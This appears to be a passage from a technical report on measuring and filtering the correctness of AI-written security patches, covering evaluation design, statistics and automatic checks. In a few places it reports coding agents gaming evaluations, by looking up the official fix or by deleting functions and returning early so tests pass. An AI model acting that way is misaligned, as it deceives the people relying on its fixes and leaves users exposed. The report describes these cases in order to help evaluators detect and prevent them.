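This case shows that an AI-assisted patch can reach users of widely deployed software without fully fixing the vulnerability, which attackers may already be trying to exploit. One case doesn't show how often such patches fail, and people also ship incomplete fixes. The entry in the version history also doesn't show how much of the code a model wrote or whether anyone reviewed it. TrendAI recommends treating such patches as suggestions and testing them against real attacks.

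### Why the rates differ so much

The rates from Le and colleagues, Gatti Pinheiro, 1Password and Al-Maamari look less contradictory with their definitions next to them:

| Flaws and model | Divided by | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 | all attempts | PoC stopped | 90% |
| 112 bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 | all attempts | developer's test passed | 61% |
| 112 bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 | patches that stopped the PoC | developer's test passed | 67% |
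| 20 Python flaws, GPT-5.5 | all attempts | hidden security tests and regression tests passed | 50% |
| 20 Python flaws, GPT-5.5 | attempts that changed any code | hidden security tests and regression tests passed | 68–75% |
| 6 hard flaws, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | all attempts except apparent cheating | flaw closed, behaviour kept, no new flaw | 26% |
| 6 hard flaws, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | all attempts except apparent cheating | flaw closed, no new flaw | 46% |
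| 64 Java flaws, Gemini Flash | all attempts | PoC and functional tests passed | 25% |

The choice of denominator explains much of the gap. GPT-5.5 had at most 20 turns per flaw in the Python experiment, and in 16 to 20 of its 60 runs it stopped without changing anything. Leaving those runs out raises the success rate from 50% to about 70%, close to the Northwestern figure. 1Password's 26% is also a share of all attempts, and the share of correct patches among those that pass a project's checks is probably higher.

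The success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. The same Opus 4.7 patches score 90% when judged by the PoC and 61% when judged by the developer's test. The 90% and 1Password's 26% can both be right, because a PoC tests only one attack, while 1Password required a patch to close every known route and leave normal behaviour alone.

Some of the remaining difference in results comes from how hard the vulnerabilities are to fix. Al-Maamari's results for loops and permission checks show this within one experiment, as do the Northwestern study's results for three groups of languages. With Sonnet 4.0, 39% of the C and C++ patches that stopped the PoC passed the developer's test, compared with 60% for Go and 67% for Rust. Difficulty also varied between studies, since Gatti Pinheiro excluded fixes that required major restructuring, whereas 1Password looked for complicated ones.

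In the Python experiment, the five models together solved 49% of runs with the full advisory, 39% with only a description of the attack, and 36% with the location of the flaw and a slight hint. More information helped overall, though the differences for any single model could be chance.

But a hint can raise the number of patches that pass and lower the share of them that are correct. Le and colleagues reran the 62 Go bugs with Sonnet 4.0, this time showing the agent the PoC's source code. The number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30, so the share of PoC-stopping patches that were correct fell from 60% to 51%. In the C and C++ projects, where most PoCs were files that a model can't easily read, showing the PoC changed neither count.

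Agents in the usual repair loop have the PoC, so the 67% for Opus 4.7, which comes from runs without it, may be too high for that loop. The best agents on the contest's flaws did have the crashing input, and about 80% of their plausible patches were correct, which suggests that the loss isn't inevitable.

For compact repairs in well-maintained projects, a sensible starting estimate in late 2026 is that two in three AI patches are correct. The estimate should be lower for C code, for permissions and input validation, and for any flaw that an attacker can reach by several routes. For flaws as hard as 1Password's, even an estimate of 56% would assume flawless security tests. None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better, but nobody has yet measured by how much on flaws of this kind.

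## Measuring the correctness rate on one's own code

Published rates come from other people's projects, agents and checks. A project can measure its own rate by running its repair loop on vulnerabilities it has already fixed, then having people compare the passing patches with the official fixes.

### Collect past vulnerabilities

The sample should start with every vulnerability whose fix became public after the model's training data ends, because older fixes may be in that data. It is also useful to run the agent on some older vulnerabilities. If it does much better on those, training on the published fixes is probably helping, and the cut-off date may need to be later.

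Each case needs the vulnerable code, a PoC, the official fix and, if there is one, the developer's test. Before the agent sees a case, someone should confirm that the PoC works on the vulnerable version and fails on the fixed one, and that the fixed version passes every test. One run of the PoC may not be enough. Even ten runs, the number Le and colleagues used at Northwestern, have about a 3% chance of missing a crash that happens in 30% of runs.

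Discarding cases that are hard to reproduce can make the measured rate too high, because those bugs are often hard to repair too. It helps to keep a list of the discarded cases and the reasons. If most of the timing bugs were discarded, the measured rate doesn't apply to timing bugs.

### Hide the answers and run the production loop

The agent must not be able to look up the official fix, which several agents in the Northwestern study did. Deleting later commits from the main branch isn't enough, since copies can survive in tags, in references to the remote repository and in Git's log of recent positions. For its Python tasks, SWE-bench clears all of these and then has Git delete everything that is no longer referenced. Replacing the whole history with a single commit is simpler, but it also removes earlier fixes that the agent could use in production.

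Evaluators should use a control outside the agent's own settings to block all network access except the connection to the model, and should keep the official fix and the developer's test on a system that the agent can't reach. If a leak remains, the agent's log may show it searching for the issue number, or its patch may match the official one, including the variable names.

Everything else should be the same as in production: the model, agent program, prompt, time limit, number of retries and checks. Small differences can change the results. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 18 to 23 out of 25, and the number that passed the developer's test rose from 7 to 9. The instructions therefore produced more patches to release, but the share of PoC-stopping patches that passed the developer's test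 stayed at 39%.

The correctness rate also depends on when the tool stops searching. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a repair tool keep every patch that passed the tests for a collection of Java faults, and 47 of 1,311 (4%) were correct. In an earlier set of patches for the same collection, from 21 other tools that mostly stopped at the first patch that passed, 248 of 902 (27%) were correct. The tools differ in other ways, but a rate measured on a tool that keeps every passing patch clearly can't be used as the rate for one that stops early.

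Some failures come from the test setup. In one Northwestern configuration, Claude Code used a second model to check whether each shell command was safe. The researchers' server didn't recognise that model's name, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. An agent that runs 30 commands loses an hour this way and may run out of time on large projects. The only symptom was that commands took far longer in the runs than by hand. Recording such cases as setup errors and rerunning them keeps the large projects from dropping out of the sample.

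### Have two people label each plausible patch

The first step is to write down what counts as correct, before anyone reads a patch. Two people then label each patch independently, using the patch, the official fix, the bug report and the full source code. Yang and colleagues worked this way, with a third person who consulted the bug report and settled disagreements. It helps to have separate labels for patches that leave the flaw unfixed and patches that break something else. Labellers should also be able to answer "don't know".

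Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how reliable correctness labels are. They had 35 professional developers label 189 machine-written Java patches, with five developers comparing each patch with the original developer's fix. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%), and a majority agreed on 187.

Raw agreement can mislead when most patches are correct. Two people who each label 90% of patches correct at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

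kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The 35 developers' pairwise scores averaged 0.69, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

The developers gave five labels to each of the 189 patches, 945 in total, and each developer spent at most an hour, so a label took about two minutes on average. The researchers later asked some developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them that they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their label. Security patches deserve more than two minutes each, and a second look at every disputed patch takes little extra work.

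People who build a repair tool tend to judge its patches more generously than independent reviewers do. The tool developers' labels matched the independent majority on 89% of the 187 patches, but most of the disagreements were over patches that the developers called correct and the majority did not. In total, the developers called 43 patches correct, and the independent majority called 35 correct. Whoever set up the repair loop should therefore not label its patches.

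### Check the labels with generated tests

Reading misses some faults that running the program reveals. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* re-examined 257 Java patches that earlier studies had labelled correct. Of these, 160 had the same code as the developer's fix, and people had judged the other 97 equivalent to it. Tests generated from the developer's fixed version showed that 10 of the 97 were wrong, and the people who had labelled those 10 agreed. Further reading found two more.

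In two of the 10 cases, the patch added the right statement but put it one or two lines too early, before an `if` instead of inside it. The program then ran out of memory on some inputs, and a reader could hardly have guessed this from the code.

All 12 errors were on patches whose text differs from the official fix. Language models' patches usually differ from it, so their labels are more likely to be wrong in this way. If 12% of the "correct" labels on one's own code were also wrong, and no correct patch was labelled wrong, a measured rate of 80% would mean a true rate of about 70%.

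Generated tests can't replace the labellers. In the same study, they caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled wrong (72%). In an earlier study by Le, Bao and colleagues, two test generators each caught about a fifth of the wrong patches, and together they caught a third. Much of the difference comes from the choice of generator, since EvoSuite, the best one in the later study, caught 65% by itself. The tests also caught fewer wrong patches when they reached little of the code, as in one large project where they caught only 9 of 37.

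A correct patch can also fail a test, as six of the 257 patches did. In one case, the developer's fix looked up some results in a table, while the patch calculated them and got a different final digit. In another, the test set an accuracy to a negative number, which makes no sense. So a person has to look at each failure. Some generated tests also give different results from one run to the next, so it helps to run every test several times on the official fix first and discard any that fail.

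Even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is correct. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a fault in a charting library. One research group called it correct, another called it wrong and a third couldn't tell, while the independent developers called it wrong. After discussing it by email, the second and third groups agreed that it was correct. A team can account for disputed patches by calculating the correctness rate twice, counting them all as right and then all as wrong. If the two rates lead to different release decisions, the labels need more work.

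### Compute the rate and its interval

Divide the number of correct patches by the number of plausible ones, leaving out any patch that failed a check.

The result also depends on which vulnerabilities happened to be in the sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in 95% of samples. The Wilson interval works well for a share such as this one. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of patches and z = 1.96, it runs between

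(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the Northwestern study, 68 of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC also passed the developer's test, so p is 0.673. The middle of the interval is (0.673 + 0.019) / 1.038 = 0.667, and it extends 0.090 to each side, so the true rate is probably between 58% and 76%. In Python's SciPy library, `binomtest(68, 101).proportion_ci(0.95, "wilson")` gives the same interval.

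The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same range here but fails on small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. If all 10 patches in a sample are right, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both on simulated data. With 100 observations, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval.

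### How many patches a clean record needs

Suppose every patch in the sample is right. If the true correctness rate is p, the chance that n independent patches are all right is pⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is above p, the sample must be large enough that a rate of p or lower would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

The inequality turns round because ln p is negative. For p = 0.95, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the sample needs 59 patches. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the share of wrong patches one is willing to accept. A single wrong patch makes the requirement much larger:

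| To show that more than this share is right | Patches needed if none is wrong | Patches needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The sample size should be fixed in advance, because someone who adds patches after each disappointing result and stops at the first good one will reach the target by luck more than 5% of the time.

Few projects have 299 recent vulnerabilities with known fixes, so hardly any can show a rate above 99% from their own history. Pooling cases with other projects helps if they use the same loop and have similar code. Even a loop that is right 99% of the time can fail the test, because it has only a 55% chance of producing 59 correct patches in a row.

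The table also assumes that every label is correct. If the labellers notice only half of the wrong patches, showing a correctness rate above 99% takes 598 patches with no errors found, instead of 299.

### Why a thousand patches for one vulnerability are not a thousand observations

Running the agent many times on each vulnerability is a poor way to reach 299. A thousand patches for one vulnerability show how often the agent repairs that vulnerability, but almost nothing about how often it will repair the next one. Nearly all of them may be right if the fault is a missing length check, and nearly all may be wrong if the repair requires knowing that Wireshark's packet lengths come from the sender. Wrong patches clustered by vulnerability in this way in Team Atlanta's 2026 test.

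Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. With m patches for each vulnerability, n patches in all are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Here r is the correlation between two patches for the same vulnerability, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When r is 1, each vulnerability counts once, however many patches it has.

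Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, so that r, the correlation between results on the same question, is one third. At that value, a thousand patches for one vulnerability give only as much information as 1,000 / 334, or about three, independent patches. Ten patches for each of 100 vulnerabilities give as much as 250. Miller also found clustering in real tests of language models, where ignoring it made the error estimate as little as a third of its correct size.

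The simplest remedy is to run the loop once per vulnerability, as in production, and put the number of plausible patches into the Wilson formula. If the loop runs several times per vulnerability, software such as *evalci* (2026) can estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random from the sample. Bowyer and colleagues found that such resampling gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters was reliable at every size they tried. Several vulnerabilities with the same cause, such as one mistake copied into five files, also form a cluster.

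### Break the rate down by type of vulnerability

An overall rate can hide large differences between types of flaw. Suppose 54 of 60 patches for missing length checks are correct, but only 16 of 40 patches for permissions flaws are. The overall rate is 70%, but the intervals are 80 to 95% for length checks and 26 to 55% for permissions, so a project could reasonably treat the two differently. The overall rate would also fall if permissions flaws made up a larger share of the total next year, even if the agent stayed the same.

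Small groups give wide intervals. If 8 of 10 patches are correct, the interval runs from 49 to 94%, which is too wide for most decisions. It is better to choose a few groups before looking at the results, because someone who tries 20 ways of dividing the patches will probably find a group that looks safe by chance.

### Repeat when the model changes

Changing the model, agent program, prompt or set of checks requires a new measurement of the correctness rate. The share of patches that pass the PoC can't replace this measurement. In *PatchBench*, four agents stopped the original PoC in 96.2 to 98.1% of cases but solved 42.3 to 59.2% of tasks under fuller checks.

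Running the old and new models on the same vulnerabilities makes the comparison more precise, because both get the same mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose both produce plausible patches for the same 100 vulnerabilities, and the old model gets 70 right and the new one 78. The new model gets 14 right that the old one got wrong, and 6 wrong that the old one got right. By Miller's method for paired results, the improvement is 8 points, give or take 9, so the new model may be no better. Treating the two as separate samples would widen the margin to 12.

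The old sample also becomes less useful with each new model, because the new model's training data may include fixes that were too recent for the previous one. A rise in the measured correctness rate may then be partly due to the model having memorized those fixes. Each repeat of the measurement therefore needs vulnerabilities from after the new model's cut-off date, and the release decision should be based on the results for those vulnerabilities.

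## Automatic checks that catch wrong patches, and what they miss

A project that knows its correctness rate can try to raise it by adding automatic checks between the repair loop and the release. Every check lets some wrong patches through, and most also reject some correct ones. Several of the best published results come from checks that compare a patch with the official fix, which is usually unavailable at release.

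### What a check does to the correctness rate

Suppose a share q of the plausible patches are correct. A further check keeps a share a of the correct ones and has a catch rate of r, so it lets a share 1 − r of the wrong ones through. The correctness rate among the patches that remain is

q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)(1 − r))

With q = 0.67 (the earlier estimate for compact security fixes), a = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the result is 0.86. Out of 100 plausible patches, the check keeps about 60 of the 67 correct ones and lets through about 10 of the 33 wrong ones. One in seven of the remaining patches is wrong, compared with one in three before the check.

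Passing the check multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by a / (1 − r), which is 3 here, so the odds rise from about 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A check that rejects 90% of wrong patches still only doubles the odds if it also rejects 80% of correct ones, and a check that rejects patches at random leaves the odds unchanged. A correct patch that fails the check can still go to a reviewer, but the vulnerability stays open in the meantime.

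### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, built a tool called PATCH-SIM that uses generated inputs without knowing what the program should do with them. They assumed that a correct patch hardly changes the runs that were already fine but does change the runs that failed. They also assumed that two inputs which take similar paths through the program either both trigger the fault or both avoid it. The tool works in three steps:

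1. It generates random inputs for three minutes and keeps up to 20 that reach the patched function.
2. It runs each input on the unpatched program and records the sequence of statements that the program executes. It then finds the original test with the most similar sequence and gives the new input that test's result, pass or fail.
3. It runs every test on the patched program too, and measures how far each sequence has moved. It rejects the patch if any passing test has moved by 0.25 or more, or if the passing test that moved furthest has moved at least as far as the failing tests did on average.

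The distance between two sequences A and B is

1 − |LCS(A, B)| / max(|A|, |B|)

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of statements that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical runs have distance 0, and runs with no statement in common have distance 1.

In one case, a charting library crashed when it had no data to draw. A repair tool stopped the crash by making the drawing function return immediately. The tests passed because they checked only that no error occurred. But a test that had drawn a chart before the patch now skipped all the drawing code, and that change was large enough to show that the patch was wrong.

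On 139 patches from older Java repair tools, PATCH-SIM caught 62 of the 110 wrong ones (56%) and kept all 29 correct ones. It still caught 54 without generated inputs, so most of the benefit came from watching how the project's own tests ran. Checking a patch usually took 5 to 10 minutes.

The tool rejected none of the 29 correct patches, but with a sample that small, the true rate at which it rejects correct patches could be almost 10%. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 fixes written by developers, it rejected 16 (8%). Ten of those 16 fixes barely changed how the passing tests behaved but made them run different statements, for instance by calling another function that does the same job. Language models often restructure code in this way, so the tool could reject a larger share of their correct patches.

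Later results vary a lot. In the ComPass paper, Zhang, Shang and colleagues list PATCH-SIM as catching only 39% of the wrong patches in a larger set of Java patches. Of the patches it rejected there, 83% were wrong, and it classified 49.5% of all patches correctly. These figures imply that it also rejected about 22% of the correct patches. At those rates, filtering would raise the share of correct patches from 67% to only about 72%. On the paper's own benchmark, PATCH-SIM caught 79% of the wrong patches.

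### Rules against suspicious edits

A check that takes much less work looks only at the edit. Researchers have defined seven "anti-patterns", kinds of change typical of wrong patches, such as deleting functionality. When Xiong and colleagues applied them by hand to the same 139 patches, the rules rejected 27 wrong patches and one correct one.

Rules like these work better on GenProg's deletions than on the incomplete fixes that language models often write, but they are still useful. Team Atlanta noticed that some agents in its patching system, *PatchIsland*, quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early. These patches often passed when a project had few functional tests.

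A rule can also reject a correct repair. For example, the accepted repair for the Log4j2 flaw was to disable lookups, which a rule against deleting functionality would forbid. So it is better to have a reviewer check a patch that breaks a rule than to discard it.

### Inferred invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds every time a program reaches a certain point, for example that a length is never negative. The tool Daikon finds invariants by recording which of 311 kinds of condition held each time while a program's tests ran. These are only likely invariants, because an input outside the tests may break them.

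*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses Daikon to infer which conditions hold in the faulty program, the officially fixed version and the version with the machine-written patch. It treats conditions that hold in both the faulty and the officially fixed versions as intended behaviour, and conditions that hold only in the faulty version as signs of the fault. It rejects a patch that breaks the intended behaviour or preserves the fault. If neither rule applies, a trained classifier compares the code.

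One fault was an endless loop in a mathematics library. The official fix stops the loop once the calculation has converged, which can take many rounds. The patch from Kali, the tool that only removes functionality, returned after one round. Daikon found that a call to the function always increased the counter of rounds in the faulty and officially fixed versions, but always increased it by exactly one in Kali's version. Invalidator rejected the patch because this stricter condition held in neither of the other versions. Such a difference is hard to find with generated tests, because at least one test must use an input that reveals it.

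The tool caught 86 of 109 wrong patches and wrongly rejected 3 of 30 correct ones, but it needs the official fix. When Le-Cong and colleagues ran its classifier alone, it caught 74 wrong patches with the official fix and 36 without it. A project without the official fix can still infer invariants from normal runs of the vulnerable program, as ClearView did, but it then has no way to tell which invariants the patch should preserve and which belong to the fault.

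### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

A classifier learns from patches that people or tests have already labelled correct or wrong, and predicts the label of a new patch. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) presents an early example, ODS. ODS turns a patch into 202 features, such as whether the patch adds a null check, wraps code in a condition or moves code elsewhere, and an ensemble of decision trees uses them to estimate the chance that the patch is wrong. ODS caught 70% of wrong patches, and 94.7% of the patches it rejected were wrong. It was 138 times faster than PATCH-SIM because it never runs the program.

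In the training data, all 8,299 wrong patches came from repair tools and all 2,003 correct ones were written by people. A classifier can do well on such data partly by recognising whether a tool or a person wrote the patch, which would not help it identify correct patches written by tools.

Le-Cong and colleagues compared several checks on Xiong's 139 patches, counting 109 as wrong and 30 as correct. The last column applies the filter formula to their results, with a starting rate of 67%.

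| Check | Needs the official fix | Wrong patches caught (of 109) | Correct patches lost (of 30) | Correctness rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against suspicious edits | no | 27 | 1 | 72% |
| CodeBERT classifier without the official fix | no | 36 | 2 | 74% |
| PATCH-SIM | no | 62 | 0 | 82% |
| ODS | no | 70 | 5 | 83% |
| Random tests generated from the official fix | yes | 70 | 5 | 83% |
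| CodeBERT classifier with the official fix | yes | 74 | 3 | 85% |
| Invalidator | yes | 86 | 3 | 90% |

CodeBERT is a small language model for code. The last column is useful for comparing the checks but not for predicting how well they would work in 2026, because the patches come from older tools and only 30 of them were correct. Le-Cong and colleagues also suspect that PATCH-SIM rejected no correct patches because its developers had tuned it on the patches in this test.

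Newer classifiers do better in laboratory tests. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models on 2,274 Java patches. The best, which represents code as a graph of its structure and data flow, was right 84% of the time. A much simpler one based on word frequencies reached 80%, so the choice of representation made only a modest difference. Combining two representations often helped, but adding a third to one such pair lowered the results by 3.34% on average.

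ComPass, also from 2026, reached 88% on the same number of patches. Its developers rewrote code in ways that don't change what it does, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and trained the model to treat the original and rewritten versions as alike. The model still never runs the code. It accepted one wrong patch that added a null check, which could never take effect because an earlier line already handled that case.

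### Why classifiers do worse on new tools and projects

The 88% comes from cross-validation, in which researchers split one collection of patches at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. Patches from the same project, and often from the same repair tool, therefore appear in both the training and test sets. When Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested ComPass on a charting library left out of the training data, its accuracy fell to 81%. The share of correct patches it rejected nearly doubled, from about 12% to about 22% (calculated from their figures).

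Classifiers can lose more accuracy when patches come from a repair tool they weren't trained on. In *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on patches from 21 of 22 tools and tested them on patches from the one left out. For GenProg, where 24 of the 25 patches were wrong, CodeBERT was right 96% of the time and a classifier called Cache 92%. For ACS, where 29 of the 37 patches were correct, they were right only 43% and 28% of the time.

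The classifiers had apparently learned, among other things, that most machine-written patches are wrong. Across all 22 tools, 646 of 825 patches were wrong, so a rule that rejected every patch, and therefore released none, would have been right 78% of the time. On the same patches, all three classifiers did worse. CodeBERT was right 77% of the time, Cache 76% and ODS 62%.

A classifier uses whatever separates correct from wrong patches in its training data. This may be a real sign of a fault, one tool's templates, one project's naming habits or the share of wrong patches. Only real signs of a fault are likely to carry over to new patches. A 2026 agent whose plausible patches are right two times in three is closer to ACS than to GenProg in its share of wrong patches, and its security patches for C programs differ greatly from the patches for Java bugs in these collections. Anyone using a classifier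 should test it on labelled patches from their own loop and report a and r separately, because a single accuracy figure hides a tendency to reject everything.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge a patch, and it needs few or no labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues gave StarCoder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the patch, a description of the bug, the failing test and up to ten similar patches with their labels. They compared how likely the model was to write "correct" or "wrong" next. The model was right for 84% of the patches from the 22 tools, six points better than rejecting every patch, and for 68% of those from ACS.

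*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often conclude that correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A long instruction to look for every possible fault may therefore catch more wrong patches but also reject more correct ones.

A rejection count alone doesn't show whether the judge caught wrong patches or rejected correct ones. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with a written list of requirements rejected 219 of 504 patches (43%) that had passed the tests for the bug. Many of its reasons were familiar problems, such as an incomplete fix or a cause left in place. But it also mentioned compilation errors for five patches that had compiled and passed.

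Researchers often show the judge the official fix, which makes its task much easier. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that, for 79 Linux kernel crash bugs, a judge agreed about 90% of the time with people who had compared agents' patches with the developers'. That is good enough to speed up the labelling of past patches, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do when no official fix exists.

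An older result is even harder to use. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was right only 62% of the time, but they had instructed it to set a field named `is_overfitting` to 0 if the patch *was* overfitting. This reversed coding may have caused some of the errors.

A model's objections to a patch are more reliable when it has to demonstrate the fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) had models from two families judge patches without seeing the official fix or the tests. A model that called a patch incorrect had to supply a script showing the fault, and the researchers ran the script on the original code, the official fix and the patch. Models from both families called 172 patches incorrect but produced no working script, and the researchers left those patches undetermined.

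They also turned some of the faults into permanent tests, keeping a test only if the official fix and every other acceptable patch passed it. These tests rejected 264 of 484 known wrong patches (55%). For most of the tasks without such a test, every passing patch except the official fix was wrong, so there was no acceptable alternative to check a new test against. When a new patch is released, there is no official fix to check against either, and a person may have to decide whether the judge's script shows a fault or only a different design.

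A judge's measured error rate may not hold after the agent changes, because the patches change too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) treats the judge's error as dependent on the agent's version.

### Fuzzing the patched program

Fuzzing the patched program under a sanitizer doesn't require labels or an official fix. If the fuzzer starts from the PoC, many of its inputs stay close to the original flaw. *PatchBench* combines fuzzing from the PoC with ordinary fuzzing, which explores the rest of the program.

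A crash is strong evidence against a patch, provided that the unpatched program doesn't crash on the same input for an unrelated reason. A run without crashes is weaker evidence that the patch is correct. If each input has a chance f of triggering a remaining flaw, the chance that N independent inputs all miss it is (1 − f)^N. For a flaw that one input in a million triggers, a million inputs will all miss it 37% of the time. Fuzzers use earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why five minutes without a crash is weak evidence that no hard-to-reach flaw remains.

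Crashes also reveal only some kinds of wrong patch. Xiong and colleagues tested a check that rejects a patch only if it causes a new runtime error. It caught none of their 110 wrong Java patches with up to 20 generated tests each, and 3 with up to 50. Sanitizers can find more errors in C programs, but a wrong patch can stop the crash without leaving an error they can detect. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* describes kernel patches that set a variable to a valid value where the code should have returned an error. The kernel then kept running in a wrong state. A 2025 survey, *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, warns that this kind of validation can't guarantee unchanged functionality.

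A check has to compare outputs to find changes in behaviour. *PatchBench* runs harmless inputs through the patched program and the officially fixed one and requires the same result. *DeepDiff* (2026) instead compares the patched program with the vulnerable one, which is always available. It assumes the vulnerable program behaves as intended on any input that doesn't crash it, and requires the patch to preserve that behaviour.

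This would catch the Commons Compress patch that rewrote relative links as absolute paths, because the original code unpacked ordinary archives properly. It would miss the truncating patch for `store`, which differs from the right fix only when n is above 64. For those values the original overflows the buffer, so there is no behaviour to compare with. It would also miss the patch to `finish` that left records without a comment out of the total, because the original crashed on exactly those records.

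The method also depends on the flaw causing a crash. If a program lets an ordinary user delete other people's files, it does so without crashing, and a strict comparison would reject the repair because it changes the program's behavior. For permissions flaws, somebody has to mark which requests the program should refuse.

### Searching for variants of the same flaw

The simplest way to search for variants is to keep every input that has triggered a crash and rerun them against each new patch. *PatchIsland* does this, and also checks whether an existing patch already stops each new crash. When a new patch arrives, it reruns the crashes still waiting for a patch and the inputs behind earlier patches. If the new patch stops every crash that an earlier patch did, *PatchIsland* replaces the earlier patch with the new one.

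The developers note that choosing the patch that stops the most crashes can favour a large, complicated change that deals with several separate flaws over a good repair of one.

The replay should treat any crash as a failure, not just a repeat of the original one. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, some agents fixed only part of a kernel component, and the same input then caused a different crash in that component. A check that looked only for the old error message would have accepted those patches.

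Replaying known inputs rejects almost no correct patches, as long as each input really triggers the flaw being patched, but it can't find a route to the flaw that nobody has tried. For flaws that don't crash, such as LiteLLM's command injection, a model can write new attacks. Searching the source code for other copies of the mistake is also worthwhile, and would have found the second copy of mongoose's code, which the agents in the contest overlooked.

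### Proving a property

Fuzzing tries some inputs, while a formal proof covers all of them. A person writes a property in logic, and a program called a verifier shows that the code satisfies it for every input, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. In the last case, the patch may still be correct, so it makes sense to send it to a reviewer.

For `store`, the obvious security property is that the function never writes past the 64th byte of the buffer. The patch that rejects only n = 100 fails it, and a verifier could report n = 65 as a counterexample. The truncating patch and the correct fix both satisfy it. A second property, that the function returns 0 only if it has copied all n bytes, rules out truncation. But a function that does nothing except return an error satisfies both properties, so a third must require the function to succeed for every n up to 64.

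Even three properties don't specify whether the buffer must keep its old contents after an error, which matters if callers go on using it. The proof also depends on the buffer having 64 bytes and `source` holding at least n. If a caller passes a 32-byte buffer, the program can overflow even though the proof is valid.

A proof therefore catches every patch that breaks the stated property, under the stated assumptions, but it misses patches that are wrong in other ways. The property itself can also be wrong. For example, if the documentation allowed truncation, as it does for `snprintf`, the second property would reject a correct patch. Proofs are most useful for narrow requirements that people can agree on, such as memory bounds. Other checks should cover the program's normal behaviour. A language model can write both the patch and the property, so a person should at least read the property,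 which is often shorter than the code.

### Why a second check adds less than the first

Suppose two checks each keep 90% of correct patches and catch 70% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second check triples the odds that a remaining patch is correct, just as the first did. Of the original 100 plausible patches, about 54 correct and 3 wrong ones would remain, so 95% of the remaining patches would be correct.

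That is usually too optimistic, because some wrong patches are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the wrong patches are obvious and each check catches 95% of those, while the other half are subtle and each check catches 45%. Each check still catches 70% overall. But nearly all the wrong patches that pass the first check are subtle, so the second catches only about half of them. About 5 wrong patches remain instead of 3, and the correctness rate is 92%. If the second check missed exactly the same wrong patches as the first, the rate would stay at 86%.

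Using the same model to write and judge patches probably comes closest to that last case. A model that relies on Wireshark's `tvb_reported_length` when writing a patch is likely to rely on it again when judging one. Using a model from another company may not help, because many of the agents in Team Atlanta's test made that mistake. Withholding the writer's explanation from the judge at least prevents the explanation from passing the mistake on.

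Different checks that run code can also miss the same wrong patches. In nearly half of the cases where PATCH-SIM missed a wrong patch, the failing test was the only one that reached the patched function. In more than half, the generated inputs were inadequate. Another check that used the same tests or the same generator would probably miss many of those patches too.

Checks that rely on different evidence overlap less. PATCH-SIM caught 13 of the 27 wrong patches that broke a rule against suspicious edits, and about 15 would be expected if the two checks were unrelated. Together they caught 76 of the 110 wrong patches. Le-Cong and colleagues found that Invalidator, ODS and the random tests together caught 107 of 109 wrong patches, which is also about what unrelated checks would catch. However, rejecting every patch that any of the three flags would also discard between 5 and 13 of the 30 correct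 ones, and two of the three need the official fix.

Measuring each additional check only on the patches that passed the earlier ones accounts for overlap. In the formula, q is then the correctness rate among those patches, and a and r describe the new check's effect on them. Published catch rates mostly apply to patches that had passed only a project's tests, so catch rates should be lower in a loop that already fuzzes its patches.

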